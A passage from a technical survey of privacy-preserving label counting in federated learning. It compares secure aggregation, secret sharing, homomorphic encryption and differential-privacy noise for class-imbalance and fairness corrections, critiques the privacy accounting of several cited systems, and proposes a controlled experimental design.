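| Noise from each client | Every client's noisy counts | 141 | One short message per client | None in the server |
| Secure aggregation | The exact total | 0 | Several rounds of messages | Not too many clients collude with the server |
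| Secure aggregation with noise | The noisy total | 1.4 | Several rounds of messages | As above, and enough clients add their noise |
| Encrypted computation | Only the agreed result, such as a set of weights | 0, or 1.4 with noise | From a fraction of a second to days | Servers or key holders don't collude |

*Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines secure aggregation with noise to collect many counts at once. The system uses Gaussian noise because the sum of many Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. For a single total at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the paper's formulas give a standard deviation of about 5, which is more than with Laplace noise but still far below 141.

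The system also reduces noise by choosing which counts to collect. Suppose a server wants totals for four pairings of group and label, for the two groups, and for the two labels. Each record affects three of these eight numbers, so Laplace noise at ε = 1 needs a scale of 3, which gives each number a standard deviation of 4.2. If the server collects only the four pairings, each record affects one number and the standard deviation is 1.4. The server can then add pairings to get the other totals, each with a standard deviation of 2. For any list of questions, HDMM, the High-Dimensional Matrix Mechanism, searches for a set of counts that can answer them with little noise.

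A dishonest client could leave out its noise, or tell the server what noise it added. To allow for up to 30% of clients doing this, each honest client adds slightly more than an equal share, so that 70% of the clients can supply all the noise variance required. If every client is honest, the standard deviation of the total noise is about 20% larger than necessary.

In a test with 1,000 clients that allowed for 5% of them being dishonest, the answers were almost as accurate as with a trusted party, while the error with client-side noise was roughly ten times as large. Collecting a large set of census counts from 3,000 simulated clients took 8.3 seconds if everyone followed the protocol, and 41.8 seconds with protection against parties that don't follow it. Each client's traffic was less than half a megabyte.

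### Hiding a record or hiding a client

All these amounts of noise protect single records. For a hospital where each patient has one record, this is the protection patients need. For a phone it is much weaker, because all the owner's records belong to the same group, and hiding one record doesn't hide the group.

*PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) includes tests on the ADS data, in which each of 109 users rated 300 advertisements, with 240 of those ratings used for training. Someone who knew all but one user's counts could subtract them from the published totals, leaving about 240 records in one group and none in the other. The noise on each total is only 1.4, so the remaining user's group would be obvious. Removing a user removes 240 records, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record is only a guarantee of ε = 240 for the user.

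Hiding all of a user's records at ε = 1 would require noise of scale 240, which has a standard deviation of 339. The four totals average 6,540, so the error would be about 5% for an average total and larger for the rarest pairing. If each user contributed only one randomly chosen record, the standard deviation would fall back to 1.4. But the totals would then average 27, so the error would still be about 5%, plus the error from random sampling.

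With enough clients, totals can be accurate even when the guarantee protects whole clients. Scott, Cormode and Maple (2024), in *Towards Robust Federated Analytics via Differentially Private Measurements of Statistical Heterogeneity*, studied private measures of how much clients differ. Each client contributes a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and the guarantee covers the whole vector. The simplest measure averages the vectors, then averages each client's distance from that mean. If each of 10,000 clients sends the share of its examples in each of ten classes, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives an error of about 0.34 percentage points in each average share at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. These averages count every client equally, so they match the pooled class mix only if clients have about the same number of examples.

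Individual profiles can't be accurate under the same guarantee. Suppose each client has examples of only one class out of ten, and all ten are equally likely. At ε = 1, whatever the server receives can be at most 2.72 times as likely for one class as for another. The server can therefore guess a client's class correctly at most 2.72 / (2.72 + 9) = 23% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Better encryption wouldn't help, because this limit applies to anything the server learns about the client. Astraea groups clients by profile, which requires information that client-level privacy hides.

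One way around this is to compare groups of clients instead of individuals. *SGFusion* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict heart rates during exercise, with a separate model for each geographical zone. Each user sends a histogram of their heart rates to a local server, which averages the histograms for its zone. A central server then measures how much the zones' averages differ, and zones with similar averages are more likely to share training updates.

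Each user can add Laplace noise to their histogram before sending it. At ε = 10, this raised the prediction error in Norway only from 20.04 to 20.07. Nguyen and colleagues explain that averaging cancels out the noise, but at ε = 10 there is hardly any to cancel, since its scale is a tenth of one record. Rounding a noisy count to the nearest whole record gives the true count 99.3% of the time, so the local server can read almost every user's histogram.

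The guarantee is also weaker than the paper states. The paper scales the noise to the largest change in any one bar of the histogram, but changing one record's label lowers one bar and raises another. Laplace noise has to cover both changes, so the correct ε for a changed label is 20.

### Secret-shared counts in PrivFairFL

PrivFairFL computes example weights for phones that each have data on one group. Several servers do the calculation together, and no single server sees a phone's group or counts. The version that runs before training has four steps:

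1. Each phone counts its favourable and unfavourable examples and records its group as 1 or 0. It splits each of these three numbers into secret shares and sends them to the servers.
2. The servers add up the counts for each pairing of group and label, using only the shares.
3. They generate Laplace noise together and add it to the four totals.
4. They calculate the weights from the noisy totals and publish them for the phones to use in training.

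Secret sharing splits a number into random pieces. With three servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 100, a phone could split the number 7 into 62, 91 and 54, which add up to 207, or 7 after wrapping around. The first server gets 62 and 91, the second gets 91 and 54, and the third gets 54 and 62. Each server lacks one piece, so it can't rule out any number from 0 to 99. Any two servers could combine their pieces to recover the number, so the method relies on at most one of the three being dishonest.

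The servers can add two secret numbers by each adding its own pieces, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. They need multiplication to add each count to the right group's total without learning which group that is. If T is a phone's group (0 or 1) and L is one of its counts, the servers add T · L to the total for group 1 and L − T · L to the total for group 0. One of these amounts is always zero, but the servers can't tell which.

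For the noise, each server contributes random bits, and combining them gives a secret number u between −0.5 and 0.5. The servers then calculate

x = −b · sgn(u) · ln(1 − 2|u|)

where sgn(u) is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of u. The result has a Laplace distribution with scale b, and no server knows its value. A scale of 1 / ε is enough for all four totals because each record belongs to only one of them. The published pseudocode differs from this formula, because it replaces sgn(u) with a comparison that returns 1 or 0. An exact implementation of the pseudocode would add no noise half the time and would never add a negative number.

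If C(s, y) is the noisy total for group s and label y, and N′ is the sum of the four totals, the weight is

W(s, y) = N′ / (4 · C(s, y))

Each pairing then counts as a quarter of the data. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women have favourable labels. The weights are 0.83 for men with favourable labels and 1.25 for men with unfavourable ones, and 2.5 and 0.63 for women. Both groups end up with 50% favourable labels, whereas standard reweighing would give both the overall rate of 40%. Pentyala and colleagues say that the protocol can also calculate the standard weights, since these need the same totals.

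Counting this way is fast. With 109 phones, it took between 0.02 and 3.55 seconds, depending on the number of servers and how far they might deviate from the protocol. In simulations with hundreds of thousands of phones, three servers that followed the protocol took about 0.8 seconds.

### Did the protocol make models fairer?

Pentyala and colleagues tested PrivFairFL on two datasets. With ADS, the task was to predict whether a user likes an advertisement. With ML-1M, a set of film ratings, they used 75 users and predicted whether each would like a film. The results are averages of three runs at ε = 1, and the gaps are differences between the groups:

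| Method | ADS accuracy | ADS equal opportunity gap | ADS statistical parity gap | ML-1M accuracy | ML-1M equal opportunity gap | ML-1M statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 85.0% | 0.089 | 0.018 | 59.0% | 0.081 | 0.091 |
| Private training only | 85.2% | 0.070 | 0.023 | 58.3% | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Private training and weights with client-side noise | 83.5% | 0.036 | 0.032 | 58.5% | 0.042 | 0.061 |
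| PrivFairFL weights | 83.6% | 0.018 | 0.036 | 58.5% | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| PrivFairFL thresholds | 85.2% | 0.008 | 0.001 | 58.5% | 0.006 | 0.045 |

On ADS, the protocol's weights halved the equal opportunity gap compared with client-side noise. But the statistical parity gap doubled from its untreated value of 0.018 to 0.036. The formula printed for that gap counts only correct favourable predictions, so it may not measure statistical parity in the usual sense.

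On ML-1M, the two ways of adding noise gave the same equal opportunity gap. Most of the improvement came from private training, which adds noise to the model updates. Private training alone reduced the gap to 0.026, and adding weights raised it to 0.042. Without the spread between runs, it is hard to know how much of any of these differences is due to chance.

The noise in the counts probably doesn't explain the difference on ADS either. With client-side noise, the standard deviation of each total is √109 × 1.4, or about 15, against an average total of 6,540. However, clients in that version also sometimes reported a random group. With the usual method, a client at ε = 1 gives its true group only 73% of the time, and each false answer puts all 240 of its records in the wrong group. PrivFairFL avoids this by using every client's true group inside the protocol. Pentyala and colleagues found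 almost no loss of accuracy or fairness with the protocol at any ε from 0.25 to 50, as expected with such large totals.

### Choosing thresholds by group

The last row of the table comes from a version that runs after training and sets a separate threshold for each group. This version had the smallest gaps on both datasets, and on ADS it was also more accurate than using the weights. Phones secret-share the model's score, the true label and the group for every training example. The servers compare each score with 1,001 thresholds between 0 and 1, and count the correct and incorrect predictions in each group. They add noise to the counts and publish the resulting true and false positive rates. One server then uses these rates to choose each group's threshold.

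The calculation is slow. The fastest run, on ML-1M with three servers that follow the protocol, took 40 minutes. The slowest, on ADS with two servers and protection against one that breaks the protocol, took about two weeks. ADS has 26,160 training examples, so the servers make about 26 million secret comparisons. Pentyala and colleagues consider the wait acceptable because the thresholds only have to be calculated once, and they suggest doing part of the work in advance, during training.

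Most of this work seems unnecessary. Each phone knows its own scores and labels, so it could make the comparisons itself and secret-share only the resulting counts. The servers would then only add them up, as they do for the weights. This wouldn't make cheating easier, because the servers already can't check the scores that phones submit.

A more serious problem is that the protocol adds too little noise for its privacy guarantee. It adds noise of scale 1 / ε to the counts at each threshold, which would be enough if it published the counts for only one threshold, but every record affects the counts at all 1,001. With independent noise at each threshold, simply adding the guarantees gives ε = 1,001 when the setting is ε = 1. The tree of intervals that Xue and Yu used to choose thresholds would avoid this, because with 1,024 intervals the privacy budget would have to cover only ten counts.

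### Counting under encryption

Systems that add up counts under homomorphic encryption differ in who holds the decryption key. Guleria, Harshan and colleagues (2024), in *On Homomorphic Encryption Based Strategies for Class Imbalance in Federated Learning*, give it to the server. In their system, FLICKER, the clients form a ring. The first client encrypts its class counts with the server's public key and passes them to the second, which adds its own counts to the encrypted numbers and passes on the result. The last client sends the sum to the server, which decrypts the totals without seeing any single client's counts.

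Without the totals, clients might discard useful data. Guleria and colleagues give the example of two clients with class counts of (10, 90) and (90, 10). Each would discard 80 of its 100 examples to balance its own classes, although the totals are already even.

If the totals are uneven, FLICKER picks a client to correct them. The server encrypts the totals, scaled to length 1, and sends them to all clients. Each client calculates how closely its own counts match the totals in direction, and the server decrypts the results. The server then has the client with the closest match add altered copies of its rare examples or discard some common ones. It repeats the process until the totals are even enough or no client can do more.

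This rule can pick the wrong client. In the four-client federation, the similarities are 0.90 for A, 0.99 for B, 0.98 for C and 0.63 for D. The server would start with B, which has no examples of classes 3 and 4. It would reach D last, even though D is the only client that can make copies of class 4.

The repeated updates also leak information. If B discards 100 examples of class 1, the total falls from 1,000 to 900, and the drop reveals to the server that B had at least 100 of them. The ring is also vulnerable to collusion. The second client receives the first client's encrypted counts before anyone has added to them, so if it forwards them to the server, the server can decrypt them.

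Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Quantification of Non-IID Degree in Federated Learning*, instead give every client the same key, which a trusted third party creates. The server averages the clients' encrypted class distributions and returns the result, which each client decrypts and compares with its own distribution. The server cannot read any of this data, but if even one client shares the key with it, it can read every client's distribution. Fed-CBS, which uses a separate selector, has a similar weakness if the selector and server cooperate.

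Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, split the key so that clients can decrypt only together. Their implementation requires every client to take part. They also keep the class totals encrypted, so that clients can't pool their counts and subtract them from the totals to find the last client's counts.

HE-OFT uses the counts to combine models in a single exchange. The clients start from the same public pre-trained model and train its last layer, which has one row of numbers for each class. If gⱼ(c) is client j's count for class c and Δⱼ(c) is the change it made to that row, the shared row is

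θ(c) = θ₀(c) + Σⱼ gⱼ(c) Δⱼ(c) / Σⱼ gⱼ(c)

where θ₀(c) is the starting row. Each client multiplies its changes by its counts before encrypting them, and the server does the addition and division without decrypting anything. In the four-client federation, D alone would determine the row for class 4. A's training may have taught its own model never to predict that class, but this wouldn't affect the shared row.

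No one decrypts the shared model either. To classify an example, a client sends the example's encrypted features, and the clients jointly decrypt only the predicted class, which only the client that asked can read. With ten clients and strong label skew, accuracy on five tasks was 61% to 79%, compared with 20% to 48% for clients training alone. The shared model was 85% to 96% as accurate as a similar model that the clients could decrypt. Each prediction took 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core, and would take a projected one to four minutes with a graphics processor.

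The basic version of the encrypted division works only for classes that make up more than 1/64 (about 1.6%) of all examples. Kanpak and colleagues describe ways to extend this range, but combining the models then takes more resources. A class that no client has would cause a division by zero, and detecting it would require either another encrypted comparison or a public list of the classes that clients hold.

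The clients also have to trust the server to follow the protocol. It could ask them to decrypt something other than a prediction, such as part of the model, and they couldn't tell the difference. Kanpak and colleagues prove that any system in which clients decrypt whatever the server presents has this weakness. They suggest having someone repeat the server's calculation or requiring a cryptographic proof that it was correct. Their tests also used too little masking noise to satisfy one of the assumptions in their security proof. If a client working with the server could send the same query about 500,000 times, the two could average out the noise and recover the key. Kanpak and colleagues recommend much more noise and a check for repeated queries.

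### Recounting when the data change

Counts go out of date when clients join or leave, or when their data change. Pentyala and colleagues suggest recalculating the weights after a set number of training rounds. But every new count of the same records uses more of the privacy budget. Ten counts at ε = 1 each give a total guarantee of ε = 10. Keeping the total at ε = 1 would limit each count to ε = 0.1 and make its noise ten times as large.

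For many counts, a more careful calculation gives a better result than simple addition. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, use a standard formula for T counts that each have a guarantee of ε₀:

ε = ε₀ √(2T ln(1/δ)) + T ε₀ (e^ε₀ − 1)

With 100 counts at ε₀ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total privacy loss is 6.3, compared with 10 if the losses are simply added. To keep the total at 0.5, ε₀ could be only about 0.009 for each count. If 30 hospitals each added their own noise at that level of privacy, the noise in a count summed across the hospitals would have a standard deviation of about 830, compared with 150 if the noise were added once to the sum. In a group of 10,000 patients, an error of 830 could change the rate of favourable predictions by about eight percentage points.

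CryptoFair-FL measures fairness repeatedly during training. Each time, every client counts its favourable and unfavourable predictions for each group, adds noise, encrypts the results and sends them to a server, which adds them up. The clients jointly decrypt only the totals, but because each client has added the full amount of noise, the totals are no more accurate than they would be without encryption.

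The paper gives an overall guarantee of ε = 0.5, but the calculation behind it contains an error. The privacy proof assumes that the combined noise shrinks as more clients take part, but it grows, as the accuracy proof correctly shows. This extra noise does improve privacy, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of clients, whereas the theorem divides ε by the full number.

Repeating a count doesn't always use more of each record's privacy budget. If clients report only the records they have added since the last count, each record is counted only once. But a phone owner's group stays the same, so the risk of revealing it still grows with each count.

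Comparing the totals before and after a client leaves can also reveal that client's profile, as with Düsing and Cimiano's successive totals. If D left the four-client federation and both totals had record-level noise at ε = 1, the noise in their difference would have a standard deviation of only 2, so D's counts of 350, 100 and 50 would still be easy to estimate.

### False reports

A client can lie about its counts to change how the server trains the model. Suppose D reports that all 500 of its examples belong to class 4, when only 50 do. The totals become (1,000, 450, 50, 500). For an even target mix, the weight for class 4 drops from 10 to 1, and the weight for class 3 rises from 3.3 to 10. The 50 real examples of class 4 then have almost no influence on the model.

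If clients sent plain reports, the server could detect that D's profile had suddenly changed or didn't fit D's earlier behaviour, but with secure aggregation it can read only the total and can't tell which client caused the change.

Some systems require each client to prove that its hidden number is within a certain range without revealing the number. Sedimo and colleagues say their protocol works with several such methods. A range proof would stop D from claiming 5,000 examples, but D could still misreport how its 500 examples are divided among classes.

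PrivFairFL's published protocol doesn't include even this check. The servers multiply each phone's counts by its group value, which should be 0 or 1. A phone that submitted 1,000 instead would add 1,000 times its counts to one group and subtract 999 times its counts from the other. Generating the noise inside the protocol stops phones from tampering with the noise but doesn't make their counts more reliable.

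CryptoFair-FL uses range proofs to support its claim of verifiable fairness. Each client proves that its count is between zero and the number of its examples. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, including 500 from a minority group, and the model gives 100 of the 500 a favourable prediction. The hospital could report 300 instead of 100, and its proof would still be valid. The system can therefore verify that the server added up the reports correctly, but not that the reports are true. In the published pseudocode, range proofs and the noise that clients add also appear only in separate procedures, so a client could prove that its true count was in range and then submit a different number as the noisy one.

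In a test that divided intensive-care records among 30 simulated hospitals, CryptoFair-FL reduced the statistical parity gap between white and non-white patients from 23.1 to 3.1 points. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.872 to 0.857. Training on all the data in one place left a gap of 1.8 points. In this test, the counts helped correct the model when hospitals reported them honestly.

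Each fairness check took 13 seconds with ten clients and about three minutes with 100. Ali and colleagues report that, with 100 clients, the check is 488 times as fast as a simple encrypted version, but that version checks every pair of clients, while adding up 100 encrypted counts takes only 99 additions.

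## Working without reported counts, and testing whether they help

A server can learn a lot about its clients' labels even if the clients never report counts, because the models they send back depend on those labels. In some federations, this weakens the privacy objection to reporting counts. It also lets the server rebalance training without asking for counts.

### What one training step reveals

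A neural network that sorts examples into classes ends in an output layer, which gives each class i a score qᵢ. The score includes a bias bᵢ, a number that the layer adds for that class whatever the input. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

sᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σ_c exp(q_c)

The usual loss for an example of class y is the cross-entropy:

−ln s_y = −q_y + ln Σ_c exp(q_c)

Raising bᵢ raises qᵢ by the same amount and leaves the other scores alone. The second term therefore has the derivative sᵢ with respect to bᵢ. The first has the derivative −1 if i is the true class, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all of client k's examples, the gradient for the bias is

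p̄ᵢ − Sₖ(i)

where p̄ᵢ is the mean probability that the model gives class i on that client's data, and Sₖ(i) is the true share of class i. One step of size η changes the bias by Δbᵢ = η(Sₖ(i) − p̄ᵢ), so

Sₖ(i) = p̄ᵢ + Δbᵢ / η

Suppose an untrained model gives all four classes a probability of 25% on every example, and client D takes one step on all its data with η = 0.1:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
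|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of D's data | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Change in bias | −0.025 | 0.045 | −0.005 | −0.015 |

The server divides the changes by 0.1 and adds 0.25 to get D's exact class shares. In FedAvg it also has D's total of 500 examples, because it uses that number to weight D's model. Multiplying the shares by 500 gives D's full profile of 0, 350, 100 and 50.

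The calculation becomes less exact as training continues, because the server doesn't know what the current model predicts on D's data, and those predictions change with every local step. To estimate them, the server needs some examples of its own or a few assumptions.

### Choosing clients from their updates

Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, use the bias changes to choose clients. Let eᵢ be the average probability that the model wrongly gives to class i on examples of other classes. They show that the expected change in bᵢ is proportional to

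Sₖ(i) · Σ_c e_c − eᵢ

The formula treats each e as fixed during local training and independent of an example's true class. For the untrained model, every e is 0.25 and the formula reduces to the one above.

In their method, HiCS-FL, the server estimates only how balanced each client's data are, without trying to recover the shares. It applies a softmax to the client's bias changes and takes the entropy of the result. This estimate can rank clients differently from the true entropy. After one step from the untrained model, it would rate B as more balanced than D, although D's true entropy is higher.

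The server first has every client train once and collects their bias changes. It then groups clients with similar changes and similar estimated entropy. In each later round, it picks a group with probability proportional to exp(γH), where H is the group's average estimated entropy, and then picks a client from that group. γ falls to zero during training, so the server is more likely to pick groups of balanced clients at first and equally likely to pick any group by the end. Lowering γ keeps the model from overfitting to a few clients.

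The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach a set accuracy when most clients had very skewed data and the rest had more even data:

| Data | Target accuracy | Random clients | HiCS-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 75% | 149 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 898 | 123 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 50% | 191 | 86 |
| THUC (Chinese news) | 80% | 83 | 27 |

This setting suits HiCS-FL because there are balanced clients to find. On a version of the news data with fewer balanced clients, HiCS-FL reached 79.7%, compared with 79.4% for the best rival method, which groups clients by their updates but ignores balance.

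HiCS-FL favours clients whose own data are balanced, whereas Astraea and Fed-CBS choose clients whose combined data are balanced. HiCS-FL would therefore not often choose a client that holds only a rare class until late in training. Chen and Vikalo also assume that the more even a client's mix is, the closer its gradient can be to the whole federation's. That is plausible if the pooled data are balanced, but in the four-client federation, D has the second most even mix and is furthest from the totals. Chen and Vikalo didn't test a version that uses the true class shares, so how much estimating balance hurts performance is unknown.

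### Estimating the totals from the combined update

HiCS-FL needs each client's own update, which secure aggregation would hide, but the method in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* needs only the combined update. The server keeps 32 labelled examples of each class and runs them through the current model, one class at a time, to measure how much each class changes the weights of the output layer. It then compares these effects with the change that the clients' training produced.

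For example, suppose the clients in a round hold 1,000 examples. The server finds that an example of class 4 moves a certain weight by 5 units, while an average example of another class moves it by 1. If the weight moved by 1,400 units in total, the number N of class 4 examples satisfies

5N + (1,000 − N) = 1,400

so N = 100. The server averages such estimates over all the weights that respond much more to class 4 than to other classes. The method assumes that examples of one class have similar effects at every client, and that the model changes little during local training. Clients report only how many examples they have in total.

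In tests on four image datasets, with 20 of 100 clients in each round, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true class mixes averaged above 0.98. But each client held equal amounts of a random number of randomly chosen classes, so guessing an even mix every time would also score high. By a rough calculation for ten classes, that guess would score about 0.96 if all clients had the same number of examples, or 0.99 if they had the same number per class. Errors on rare classes also have little effect on cosine similarity. In the four-client federation, an estimate of (1,000, 800, 0, 0) would score 0.99, although it misses both rare classes.

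The paper also uses the measured effects to correct training by giving more weight to examples of classes that the model has learned less about. With an imbalance of 100 to 1 on FEMNIST, this raised accuracy on the minority classes from 18.5% to 41.5%. On CIFAR-10 with the same imbalance, minority-class accuracy rose only from 1.0% to 3.0%.

### How accurately an attacker can recover a profile

A server could use similar methods to spy on a client. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a server that follows the training protocol but studies each model it receives. The server needs public examples of every class. It first estimates the size of the client's dataset by training simulated clients with datasets of different sizes until the length of their gradients matches the real client's. It then simulates many clients with datasets of that size but different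 class mixes, and records how well each client's model recognises each class in every round. It trains a second neural network to predict the class mix from these records, then applies that network to the real client.

Ma and colleagues trained the attack on 900 simulated clients and tested it on 300 others. The table gives the average share of a client's data that an attack would assign to the wrong class, on strongly skewed clients:

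| Data | Their attack | Earlier attack on the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| FER2013 (faces) | 4.9% | 20.7% |
| AG-News | 3.0% | 7.6% |

For D, guessing that the data is spread evenly across the classes would put 45% of it in the wrong class, so both attacks usually recover most of a profile. A real attacker would probably do somewhat worse, because the test clients came from the same simulation as the training clients.

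Adding noise to the clients' updates gave limited protection. At ε = 5, the error in the recovered profiles rose to 7.4%, and the trained model was 85.7% accurate. At ε = 1, the error was still only 13.0%, but the model's accuracy had fallen to 50.5%. The server couldn't recover profiles this accurately if ε = 1 covered everything a client sent, so the privacy guarantee must cover something smaller, such as one record or one round.

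### What reported counts add

When the server sees each client's model separately, as in Astraea, it can already estimate the client's label counts, so reporting them in plain form exposes less new information than it might seem. Reporting still makes a difference because the counts are exact, they arrive before training starts, and the server needs no skill or public data to read them. But adding noise to the counts does little to protect the privacy of clients that still send unprotected models.

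Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the combined update, so an unencrypted profile of each client's data would leak new information. Totals across clients are less of a concern because the server can already estimate them roughly from the combined update. Also collecting the totals by secure aggregation mainly makes that estimate more precise.

The bias gradient reveals class shares because the model has an output for every class. A model that predicts income has no output for sex, so group-and-label counts that separate women from men would give the server information that this calculation can't. Other attacks may still recover that information. Ma and colleagues note that some attacks try to extract attributes such as gender from updates.

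### Balancing each client's own training

Clients can also correct for imbalance themselves. In *BalanceFL*, Shuai, Shen and colleagues (2022) object to Astraea's unprotected counts on privacy grounds. They also object to estimating the totals from updates, because this needs extra data on the server and assumes that gradient size reflects the number of examples.

In BalanceFL, each client tries to produce the model it would have trained on equal numbers of every class. It picks a class at random from those it has, and then an example of that class. Rare examples come up repeatedly, so the client adds random noise to the model's internal representation of some of them. D would add noise to 71% of class 3 examples and 86% of class 4 examples. A further term in the loss discourages overconfident predictions. For classes it doesn't have, the client trains the model to keep giving the probabilities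 that the shared model gave at the start of the round.

This last step, called knowledge inheritance, matters most. With balanced sampling alone, A and B would each train equally on classes 1 and 2, C on classes 1 to 3, and D on classes 2 to 4. Class 4 would rise from 2.5% of the training examples to 8.3%, still far from an equal share of 25%. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, FedAvg's accuracy was 37.2%. Balanced sampling alone raised it to 38.4%, and knowledge inheritance alone to 49.8%. The two together reached 55.8%, and the full method 58.3%. On the five rarest classes, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 50.6%.

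Knowledge inheritance can only preserve what the shared model has already learned, so each class needs some clients that hold it and take part often enough for the model to learn it. Shuai and colleagues designed the method mainly for small federations whose clients take part repeatedly. They also assume that every class matters equally, so the method suits an even target mix.

BalanceFL should reveal less about label counts than FedAvg. With balanced sampling, D trains equally on its three classes, so the bias changes no longer reflect its counts of 350, 100 and 50 examples. The changes can still reveal which classes D has, and the BalanceFL paper acknowledges that an attacker who compromised the server might infer this.

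Another local correction, logit adjustment, changes the scores inside the loss. In *FedLTLib*'s version, a client adds τ ln πᵢ to the score of each class during training, where πᵢ is the class's frequency and τ sets the strength. If A uses its own shares with τ = 1, and the model scores all classes equally, the adjusted probabilities are 80%, 20%, 0% and 0%, the same as A's shares. The bias gradient is then zero, so A no longer pushes the model away from classes 3 and 4, and the biases in its first update contain no information about its class mix. The loss in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), known as FedLC, belongs to the same family.

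### Changing labels or answering "unknown"

Hu, Menendez and colleagues (2026), in *FedReLa*, change some labels in the training data. Each client relabels some examples of its majority classes as minority classes, choosing them by their features. This moves the boundary between the classes. Suppose inputs of a certain kind belong to a rare class with probability p, and the client relabels a share r of the others. The rare class then has a share of p + r(1 − p) among those inputs, and a model trained on the new labels predicts it when

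p > (1/2 − r) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.3, the threshold falls from 50% to 29%. The model finds more examples of the rare class but also raises more false alarms.

Hu and colleagues adapt the relabelling thresholds to each client and prove a result about how the clients' boundaries combine in the shared model. They report higher accuracy, both on minority classes and overall. The method needs no global counts, and *FedReLa* describes it as adding no traffic. But a client that relies on its own counts could correct the wrong class, as client A would if it relabelled examples of class 1 as class 2.

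*FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) lets a client's model predict "unknown". During training, each client sends the server its predictions for a shared set of unlabelled public examples instead of its model, and the server combines these into one set that all clients learn from. Normally, a model trained only on cats would classify every image as a cat. In FedCC, the client trains on both its own labelled images and the public ones, labelling each public image with a mixture of its best guess and "unknown". For a client with one class out of ten, the published formula gives the guess at most about 0.4% of the weight, so the model learns mainly to tell that class from everything else.

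The server weights each client's prediction by one minus the probability that the client's model gave to "unknown". If A's model gives "unknown" a probability of 90% for an image and D's model gives it 20%, D's prediction gets eight times as much weight as A's.

FedCC reached 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the data was divided among ten clients that each had one class. None of the other methods exceeded 12.7%, barely better than guessing. But that gap is due as much to the test as to FedCC. Clients made 20 passes over their data in each of only 15 rounds, which puts methods that average models at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues got about 44% from FedAvg with the same kind of split. FedCC also combines the predictions of all ten client models at the end, whereas FedAvg produces a single model. With milder skew, FedCC reached 74.7% and a rival method reached 76.6%.

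FedCC needs public examples that resemble the clients' data, which in its experiments made up 10% of the original training set. It also doesn't hide the clients' classes, because a model that predicts only "cat" or "unknown" reveals which classes are in its owner's data. FedSeq used such predictions to estimate clients' class mixes.

### Do local corrections replace counts?

None of these three methods competed against a version that used exact global counts, so their gains over FedAvg don't settle the question. *FedLTLib* ran 13 methods under the same conditions and listed what extra information each one needs. These are some of the results with an imbalance of 100 to 1:

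| Method | Extra information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | 64.3% | 40.6% |
| FedETF | None | 69.7% | 35.3% |
| FedLoGe | None | 71.7% | 45.0% |
| FedLC | Label statistics | 66.3% | 40.3% |
| FedYoYo | Label statistics | 80.5% | 52.8% |

FedYoYo, the best method, used label statistics, but so did one that was hardly better than FedAvg. FedYoYo also trains each client's model to give consistent answers on altered copies of the same image, so its lead may come from this training, the statistics or both.

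Local corrections can also lower accuracy when clients' class mixes differ a lot from the overall mix. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* tested a loss that gives extra weight to each client's rare classes. On MNIST, when clients' mixes were fairly similar to the overall mix, accuracy on the minority classes rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.3%. When the mixes were less similar, it fell from 45.7% to 40.4%.

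### Designing a fair test

To find out whether counts help, researchers need to change one thing at a time. The 2019 tests of Astraea, for example, had no randomly formed groups as a control. A fuller test would include seven runs:

1. FedAvg with randomly chosen clients.
2. The count-based system with its groups formed at random.
3. A local correction, in which clients use only their own counts.
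4. The count-based system with exact counts.
5. The same system with noisy counts, at the privacy level planned for real use.
6. The same system with counts that the server estimates from updates.
7. Central training on the pooled data, with the same class weights.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What equal results would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups and FedAvg | Grouping and sequential training | The chains don't help by themselves |
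| Exact counts and random groups | The information in the counts | The server can form groups without counts |
| Exact counts and local correction | Knowledge of the global mix | Clients needn't report anything |
| Noisy and exact counts | The cost of privacy | The noise does no noticeable harm |
| Estimated and exact counts | The cost of inferring counts | Reporting counts doesn't improve accuracy |
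| Exact counts and central training | Dividing the data among clients | Any remaining errors don't come from drift |

The third comparison works only if both runs use the same kind of correction, as local and global reweighing do. Comparing Astraea with the full BalanceFL method would mix the effect of global counts with the effects of noise, knowledge inheritance and a different loss.

All the federated runs should use the same number of gradient steps and the same amount of traffic. Matching the number of passes over the data isn't enough, because Astraea's augmentation nearly doubles D's data and therefore its steps. Matching both steps and traffic exactly may be impossible. With 50 clients in groups of ten, Astraea's traffic formula gives 110 model transfers per round, compared with 100 for FedAvg. Researchers can compare the runs once at equal steps and once at equal traffic, including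 the messages needed to collect the counts in the traffic. They should also tune the learning rate separately for each run, with the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a method may look better only because it takes larger steps, as may have happened with FedSLD.

### What to report

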